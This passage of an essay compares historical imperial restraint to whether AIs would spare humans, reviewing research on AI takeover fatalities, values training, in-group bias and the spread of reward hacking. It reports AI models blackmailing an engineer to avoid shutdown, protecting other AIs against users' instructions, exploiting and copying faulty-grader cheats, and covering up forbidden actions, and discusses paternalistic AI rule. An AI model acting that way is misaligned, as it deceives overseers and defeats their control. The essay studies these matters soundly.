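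Britain's campaign against the slave trade is the best evidence that values can restrain an empire even when restraint brings real losses. In 1807 Parliament banned British ships from the trade, which Britain had dominated. The navy then spent some sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave ships, and freed about 150,000 people. Over the same period, slave traders still shipped roughly three million Africans across the Atlantic. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, 1999) estimated that Britain lost more than 5,000 lives to the campaign and nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year, counting economic losses as well as government spending.

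The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery once its sugar colonies were in decline. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still growing in value when Parliament banned the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape put West Indian sugar at about 4 per cent of national income in 1805–06, which supports Drescher. Self-interest still helped the abolitionists, who in 1806 got Parliament to ban British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies by presenting the ban as a way to hurt the enemy in wartime. When Britain freed about 800,000 people in its own colonies in the 1830s, it paid their owners £20 million but did not compensate the people it freed.

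Kaufmann and Pape argue that Britain's religious abolitionists mainly wanted to rid their own country of sin. They do not conclude that Britons had come to regard Africans as equals. In their account, the abolitionists succeeded because the main political factions were evenly matched and needed their support. A few AIs that cared strongly about humans might similarly win concessions from AIs that cared less but needed their help. This is like Bob demanding protection for his dog Rosko, but on a larger scale.

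The same movement achieved much less when it tried to protect Indigenous people's land. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had led the fight in Parliament to free the slaves, chaired a parliamentary committee that in 1837 condemned settlers' treatment of Indigenous peoples. The government then appointed "protectors" for Aboriginal people in what is now the Australian state of Victoria. The protectors had little power, sheep farmers took nearly all the good land, and the scheme ended in 1849. Britain could absorb the high cost of giving up the slave trade and compensate the slaveholders, but protecting Indigenous land would have required the government to stop settlers thousands of miles away from taking the land they had come for.

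### Benevolent conquest

Concern for the weak could also lead to conquest. In 1851 the British navy bombarded Lagos, in present-day Nigeria, and replaced its ruler with a rival who promised to end the slave trade. Britain annexed the city ten years later. King Leopold II of Belgium presented his claim to the Congo as a campaign against Arab slave traders, then ran the territory on forced labour. Leopold's concern was largely a pretence, but many British abolitionists were sincere, and their success gave later governments a respectable reason to take over African states.

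The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, defended the most benevolent form of the civilizing half of Keene's dual order. He argued that society should not coerce adults for their own good, but he made an exception for "barbarians". He wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that despotism was a legitimate way to govern them as long as it aimed at their improvement and achieved it.

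An AI that cared about people might reason as Mill did, and with more justification, since it would understand economics and medicine better than the people it ruled. It might keep everyone fed and healthy while making every important decision for them. People would be safe from being killed, but they could still be coerced. An AI's values would lead it to full restraint only if it cared about people's choices as well as their welfare.

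### The cheap-kindness argument

Abolition cost Britain a noticeable share of its income for two generations, but a superhuman AI might lose almost nothing by sparing humans. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued this in a reply to Soares's post. He guessed that an AI would gain only about a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing people. The main loss from sparing them would be time, because the fastest possible industrial growth would make the Earth uninhabitable. Christiano thought that keeping it livable might slow the AI down by about a month.

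People spend more than a trillionth of their resources on many things they barely care about. Christiano estimated that a trillionth of humanity's combined resources would be about $100 a year. He thought AIs were likely to have messy preferences too, which could easily include some slight concern for the civilization that made them. If so, even that slight concern would outweigh the tiny gain from killing everyone.

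In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt put numbers on the argument for a future in which misaligned AIs have already taken over. Greenblatt thought it about 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else, such as aliens, would reward them for it. Greenblatt also estimated a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves a chance of about 70 per cent that the AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough.

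Even so, Greenblatt expected about half of all people to die and put the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. AIs might kill many people to win power, when sparing them would require a much larger sacrifice than a billionth of the AIs' resources. AIs with only a slight motive to save people might also boil the oceans and keep humans in a shelter, or keep only digital copies of their brains, which might take a thousandth of the resources needed to preserve the Earth.

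An impatient AI would give up more by being kind. If it valued each year 1 per cent less than the one before, it would lose about 0.08 per cent of the total value by delaying everything by a month, some 800,000 times as much as a billionth of that value.

Kindness to humans could also require a larger sacrifice if AIs were competing. A month's delay hardly matters to AIs as a group if the resources will still be there afterwards, but an AI that paused alone might lose them to a faster rival. If pausing meant losing 10 per cent of what it would otherwise get, it would need to care 100 million times more about humans than if it meant losing a billionth. Both Christiano and Greenblatt treat such a race as an important exception. Having several AIs of similar strength would also endanger humans most in this case. The AIs could make the sacrifice small again by agreeing to slow down together,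 but only if enough of them wanted to.

The Tasmanians faced a similar problem. Setting aside enough good land for a few hundred survivors would have cost the British Empire a tiny fraction of its wealth, and some people in London wanted them to survive. In 1830 the colonial secretary, George Murray, warned that trying to exterminate them would leave an "indelible stain" on the government's character. But the island's farmers would have borne the cost, which was substantial for them.

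### Whether slight concern would reach actual people

Yudkowsky replied to the argument that sparing Earth would take little of an AI's resources in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky, so an AI that left a gap in its solar collectors would lose that share of the Sun's energy. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. There are also far more ways to spend $77 than he could pay for.

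The analogy shows that having the means to be kind doesn't create a wish to be kind. Yudkowsky aimed it at people who thought the size of the solar system would keep humans safe, and it succeeds against them. Christiano and Greenblatt claim instead that AIs would probably have some slight wish to spare people, and the analogy doesn't address how likely that is. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. One reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted much of the reasoning but could not put the chance of even slight concern above 10 to 15 per cent, because developers who could give an AI real concern for humans would probably have prevented a takeover.

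Soares accepted that an AI might well care a little about "something kinda like humans", but said this might not save the people now alive. Someone who wants to preserve nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, which would require changing nature a great deal. An AI that liked having people around might likewise replace them with a version it liked better. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent nice. It may act nicely for other reasons, which would not lead it to share anything with people once it had power.

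*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* argues that keeping happy and free people alive is hardly ever the most efficient way to get anything else. For instance, an AI that valued human conversation could find more efficient ways to produce it. But it is also possible to care about what a creature itself wants. Some people who care about cows want them to live as cows prefer, and would not be satisfied if a more attractive animal replaced them. An AI with a little concern of this kind would have reason to leave people as they are.

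Wybalenna, the settlement on Flinders Island, shows how badly even sincere concern can fail the people it is meant to help. Robinson believed he was rescuing the Tasmanians there, but most of them died at the settlement. He gave many of them new names, dressed them in European clothes and taught them Christianity. He cared more about turning them into civilized Christians than about what they wanted, which for many was to go home.

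### Training an AI to care

Unlike the subjects of an empire, the people who build AI systems can try to shape their future rulers' values. Language models' values are much easier to shape than many researchers expected, because the models learn ideas such as honesty and harm in pretraining. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) wrote that it would be a close call for him to choose between what a typical human and Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, would each want after much reflection, though he was still very worried about later systems.

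*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on whether such values carry over to new situations. Its tests are fictional scenarios in which an AI can protect itself or its goal by harming someone. In one, a company is about to shut the AI down, and the AI learns that the man responsible for the shutdown is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed him.

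The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. Its average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1 per cent when the researchers used nearly three times as much of this material.

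They got an equally good result from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. These conversations never tempted the AI itself, so the model had to apply what it had learned to a new kind of situation. It also did better on a broader set of tests than the models trained directly on temptations. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

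In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of training on the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents of this kind can also change what a model learns from later training. Two models first trained on different statements of values learned different values from identical examples.

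*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, reports similar effects with less dramatic material. The researchers rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of unequal power, in realistic conversations that made up 5 per cent of its training. The model did better than a comparable one on 44 of 53 other tests of good behaviour, 30 of them by a statistically significant margin, and significantly worse on three. It was also harder to corrupt with hostile prompts or harmful retraining. Fairness under unequal power is close to what humans would need from a superhuman AI, although a model giving advice has nothing to gain by being unfair.

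In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, so those methods do not seem to prevent all such behaviour.

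The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious method of training on examples similar to the test generalized badly, and they don't fully understand why their better methods worked. Their models misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They suspect that a model that stops thinking of itself as Claude falls back on what it has read about AIs, much of which is science fiction. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when they asked what "you" believe instead of what Claude believes. Training can clearly instil something that carries over to new situations, but it may be tied to a character that the model could stop playing.

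AIs' care for humans would also have to last as they changed themselves or built successors. Yudkowsky notes that an easygoing AI might build a successor that is not easygoing, because that could take the least effort. An AI with slight concern for humans could similarly fail to pass it on, while one that cared a great deal would have reason to make sure its successors cared too.

Nobody can test in advance how an AI would behave if it were able to take everything. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that developers cannot put a model in every situation, and reports that models are getting better at recognizing tests. OpenAI also found that models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, so recognizing tests does not always make models look better than they are. But so far, models have been used in the real world among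 people who can correct them or switch them off. The East India Company's clerks had also grown up under laws that could punish them, and their conduct in England would have been a poor guide to what they did in Bengal.

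## How current AI systems treat other AI systems and people

Researchers can already test whether today's AI systems treat themselves and people as separate groups, mostly with methods borrowed from experiments on human prejudice. Around 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel sorted people into almost meaningless groups, such as by which of two abstract painters they preferred, and asked them to divide rewards between other participants. People gave more to members of their own group. *In-group bias* is this tendency to favour one's own group over outsiders, even when the grouping is arbitrary.

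Language models could have picked up the habit of favoring their own group from human writing. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) gave 77 models sentence openings such as "We are" to complete. Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained wrote favorably about their own group and unfavorably about others, as did some with further training. But a model can write this way about human groups without treating anyone differently, so later experiments assigned models to groups and gave them something to share out.

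### Dividing points between groups

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, repeated Tajfel's experiment with 64 AI agents running gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent played a student in one of two groups and divided points between two other students by choosing one of 13 options. In one version, option 1 gave 18 points to the first student and 6 to the second, option 7 gave each 12, and options above 7 gave more to the second student.

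When both students came from the same group, the agents' average choice was close to 7, the even split. When only the first student came from the agent's own group, the average fell to 4.17, which gave the insider roughly 15 points and the outsider 9. Two other versions with different trade-offs had averages of 4.67 and 2.84. The bias was strongest where the insider gained more than the outsider lost.

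When the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the bias disappeared. The averages rose to between 6.72 and 6.95, about the same as for two students from the same group. This result favours wider restraint and is nearly the reverse of the dual order, because the agents showed bias when dealing with other agents but not with people.

However, when the agents doubted that the people were real, they favoured their own group again, sometimes at least as strongly as they had against other agents. Wang and colleagues infer that models have learned a norm about humans that restrains a more general tendency to favour their own group. Such a norm would protect people only from AIs that recognized them as people. It might not protect a digital emulation of a person, or someone who dealt with AIs through an AI representative.

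The experiment is weaker evidence that AIs regard one another as their own kind. Every agent played a student, so in the first test they were loyal to a group of students rather than to AIs. The agents also gave up nothing by being fair, because they could not keep any of the points.

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested how agents' favoritism changes when they can keep points for themselves. The study used 18 models to build about 4,400 small societies, most with eight agents in two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. When agents had to give away all ten of their points, a group label alone widened the gap between what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra gave insiders and outsiders by 9.6 points. When agents could keep points, the label widened the gap by only 2.3. For gpt-4o-mini, the model Wang and colleagues used, the effect fell from 2.7 to 1.5 points.

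The behaviour the agents had seen in their group mattered more than the label. After ten rounds of sharing points, in which groups often came to favour themselves, the gap between insiders' and outsiders' points grew by a further 3.5 to 8 points for 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The agents also favoured strangers with the same label. Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. The table shows the insider's points minus the outsider's, so a negative number means the outsider got more.

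| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most of these agents were copying their group's behaviour rather than showing a fixed loyalty to it. Left to themselves, the agents running GPT-6 Astra split their points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so they saw almost nothing but even splits. The same model favoured insiders after reading a history in which others did so. AIs that copy in this way would help preserve an existing custom of respecting humans, as fear of being the next victim might, but they would preserve a custom of robbing humans just as readily.

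Claude Opus 5.5 is a more hopeful case, because it copied generosity toward outsiders but hardly copied favouritism toward its own group. Past generosity could also outweigh group membership. Agents running on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to an outsider who had been generous to them than to an insider who had been stingy, though the four smallest models still favoured the insider.

These results support the case for wider restraint only if AIs would treat humans like any other group, and Chen did not include a human group. Wang and colleagues did, but their agents had nothing to lose by being fair. Chen's agents could keep points but had no use for them, so neither experiment posed the choice that conquerors faced, to take something for themselves or leave it to others. Small changes in the task also made a large difference. When Chen rewrote the instructions in plain prose, the effect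 of history on one smaller model, gpt-4.1-mini, fell from 3.8 points to about zero.

### Whose word AI agents trust

AIs could also exclude people by giving less weight to what they say. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines, plainly different in length, matched a standard line. When everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, people went along with it about a third of the time.

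In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted this test for 12 publicly downloadable models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each model first answered a question correctly on its own. It then saw the question again, along with the same wrong answer from each of seven scripted participants. The researchers varied how they labelled these participants. With no labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time.

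| How the researchers divided participants | Own group gave the wrong answer | Other group gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| AIs and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

In a study that also included humans, the rate of wrong answers rose from 13.3 to 17.4 per cent when the majority were AIs. The rise is statistically significant and favours exclusion, but it is only about four extra wrong answers in every hundred. In a similar experiment with people in 1990, the rate rose from 32 to 58 per cent when the majority belonged to their own group.

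The slight fall to 11.8 per cent when the majority were human could easily be due to chance. The models trusted AIs a little more without clearly trusting humans less, and they discounted a rival model family or a group with a different colour much more heavily than they discounted people. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to take human input seriously may explain this. Alternatively, the models may have assumed that the unlabelled participants were human, in which case labelling them as human would change little.

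Models followed six mistaken AIs more often when the seventh participant was a human who gave the right answer than when it was another AI who agreed with the six. If AIs behaved this way when deciding whether one of them had broken an agreement, a human's complaint might make them more likely to side with a majority that rejected it. Explaining their reasoning before answering made the models less suggestible. They then followed an unlabelled majority only 6.7 per cent of the time, and whether the majority were AIs or humans no longer made a significant difference.

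Following a mistaken majority is very different from joining a coalition against people. The most direct evidence that AI systems might exclude humans from the restraint they show each other comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. It reports that all eight models tested sometimes worked against their users' instructions in order to protect another AI from being shut down.

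Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that AIs also divide among themselves. They put 9 to 25 agents from several model families into groups that had to agree on a leader, or on which members to vote out. The whole group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained by favoring its own model family. The agents still formed factions along family lines in all 12 experiments where they could see each other's model family, and formed no factions in the 12 experiments without these labels.

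In another 12 experiments the researchers shuffled the labels, so that agents were wrong about who their relatives were. Factions formed again, and they mostly followed the false labels. Arbitrary colours had the same effect. Across the tasks, visible family labels cut the average success rate from 96 to 81 per cent, and the groups needed about 30 per cent more rounds to decide.

Kokotajlo expects AIs to unite against humans even if they have different designs and owners. The factions in Del Giudice and colleagues' games are a reason to doubt that AIs would unite so easily, although the games included no humans for the factions to ally with or unite against. Divided AIs might compete for human support, but rivalry among European powers seldom saved other peoples from conquest.

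In nearly all these experiments, the researchers told the agents which groups existed. An AI choosing its own allies might form different groups or none at all. But agents can develop a group identity without being given one. Soffer and colleagues note that agents in a real hacking incident in 2026 began to call themselves "the swarm" and "the collective".

### A preference for AI-written text

People could lose out to AIs even if no AI meant to exclude them. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. They had five language models write their own versions, then asked the same models which product, paper or film they would choose. They showed each pair of human and AI versions in both orders, because models often prefer whichever option comes first.

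The models chose products described by GPT-4 over products described by humans 89 per cent of the time. Human judges, who did not know who had written each description, chose the products described by GPT-4 36 per cent of the time. For papers the figures were 78 per cent for models and 61 per cent for people, and for films 70 and 58 per cent. The gap disappeared for film summaries written by the older GPT-3.5. The study had 13 human judges, six for each type of text, so the human figures are rough. The models tested are also several generations old.

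Laurito and colleagues counted a preference for AI-written text as bias only where models chose it more often than people did, since some of it might simply be better. Critics questioned whether the bias had anything to do with identity. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) accepted that the models might only be reacting to a style typical of AI writing. It argued that the effect on people would be the same, because a seller who wrote a plain advertisement would lose business however good the product was.

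If models favour the style of AI writing, people can have an AI write for them, and Laurito and colleagues call the price of doing so a "gate tax". Japan similarly gained admission to European international law partly by adopting European legal forms. A bias against humans themselves would be harder to escape, because changing style would not help someone the model knew to be human.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used 21,828 choices from the original experiment to check whether each model favoured its own writing. After adjustment for the general appeal of each model's writing and how much each judge liked AI writing, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (margin of error −0.8 to 4.6), so the true figure could be zero. A shared taste for AI writing is worse for people than a strong preference for one's own writing would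 be, because it puts all AI-written text at an advantage over human writing. Models that each favoured their own text would also be biased against one another.

Language models seem to favour their own writing when they screen job applicants. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examines hiring in which employers use language models to screen applicants and many applicants use them to improve their résumés. The models preferred résumés they had written to those written by people or other models, even when the researchers controlled for quality. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) puts the bias against human-written résumés at 68 to 88 per cent, depending on the model. An applicant who used the same model as the employer would still benefit from the bias.

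### Whether one breach invites more

Restraint among many AIs also depends on what the others do after one breaks a rule. Filan calculated the chance that one of 200 AIs would seize human property by assuming that each chose independently, which is not true of agents that copy one another.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this kind of copying in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write programs, but one test for each program was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. Honest agents could submit a correct program or report the fault. The rules forbade writing a program specially to pass the faulty test.

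In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. When agents in teams could see a record of their teammates' work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a cheat that the automatic checker had accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Agents often said they copied a cheat because the checker had accepted it.

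In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw the cheats still cheated. The agents could learn from the record how to pass the test, as well as whether the reviewer approved. The first AI to rob humans might similarly show others how to do it, even if the others condemned the robbery.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Over three rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they warned that the test was faulty. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record showed no verdict on the earlier cheat, but 82 per cent did if the checker had already accepted it. AIs that wanted to protect humans would therefore do better to object before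 others came to treat a seizure as settled.

Objections can also help after the harm is done. In Chen's societies, members of a group sometimes robbed another member. The victim then reported feeling much less attached to the group. A public reprimand from the other members restored the victim's attachment more effectively than an apology or the return of the points. Agents that only watched lost about half as much attachment as the victim did. This supports the precedent argument's assumption that AIs learn from how others treat a third party, but in Chen's experiment the victim belonged to the observers' own group.

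Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule. But in another experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not.

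Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematics problems. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), they had solved 37 correctly when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The flaw became known through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant to exploit it at first but gave in to competitive pressure. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes rule-breaking that spread among agents outside the laboratory too, but cautions that those agents may already have been inclined to cheat.

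These findings favour excluding humans from the restraint to the extent that robbing humans would spread among AI systems the way cheating on a test does. It might not spread that way, because cheating on a faulty test has no victim, and the honest agents in Vaid's experiments could not pass however good their work was. Developers also train models much harder against harming people than against gaming a grader. But an AI could gain far more from robbing someone than from passing a test.

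### Systems without power over people

In all these experiments, people wrote the instructions and set the stakes, and no agent could take anything of value from those people. The results may therefore be a poor guide to what powerful AIs would do, just as the conduct of East India Company clerks in England was a poor guide to their conduct in Bengal.

Developers also train today's models to defer to people. One would expect such training to produce the even-handedness that Wang and colleagues found, and the models' willingness to heed human majorities. If this deference lasted as systems became more powerful, it would protect people even if the systems had no reason based on trade or fear to show restraint. However, the doubts about whether training instils lasting values also apply to deference.

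The source of the models' greater trust in AI majorities is less clear. Soffer and colleagues point out that developers publish a great deal about how models should treat users, but very little about how much weight they should give another AI's opinion. The models might have picked up the favouritism from human writing, or developers might be reinforcing it by rewarding agents for working well together. Such rewards could strengthen it as more AIs train in teams, even if developers never intended to teach AIs to side with one another.
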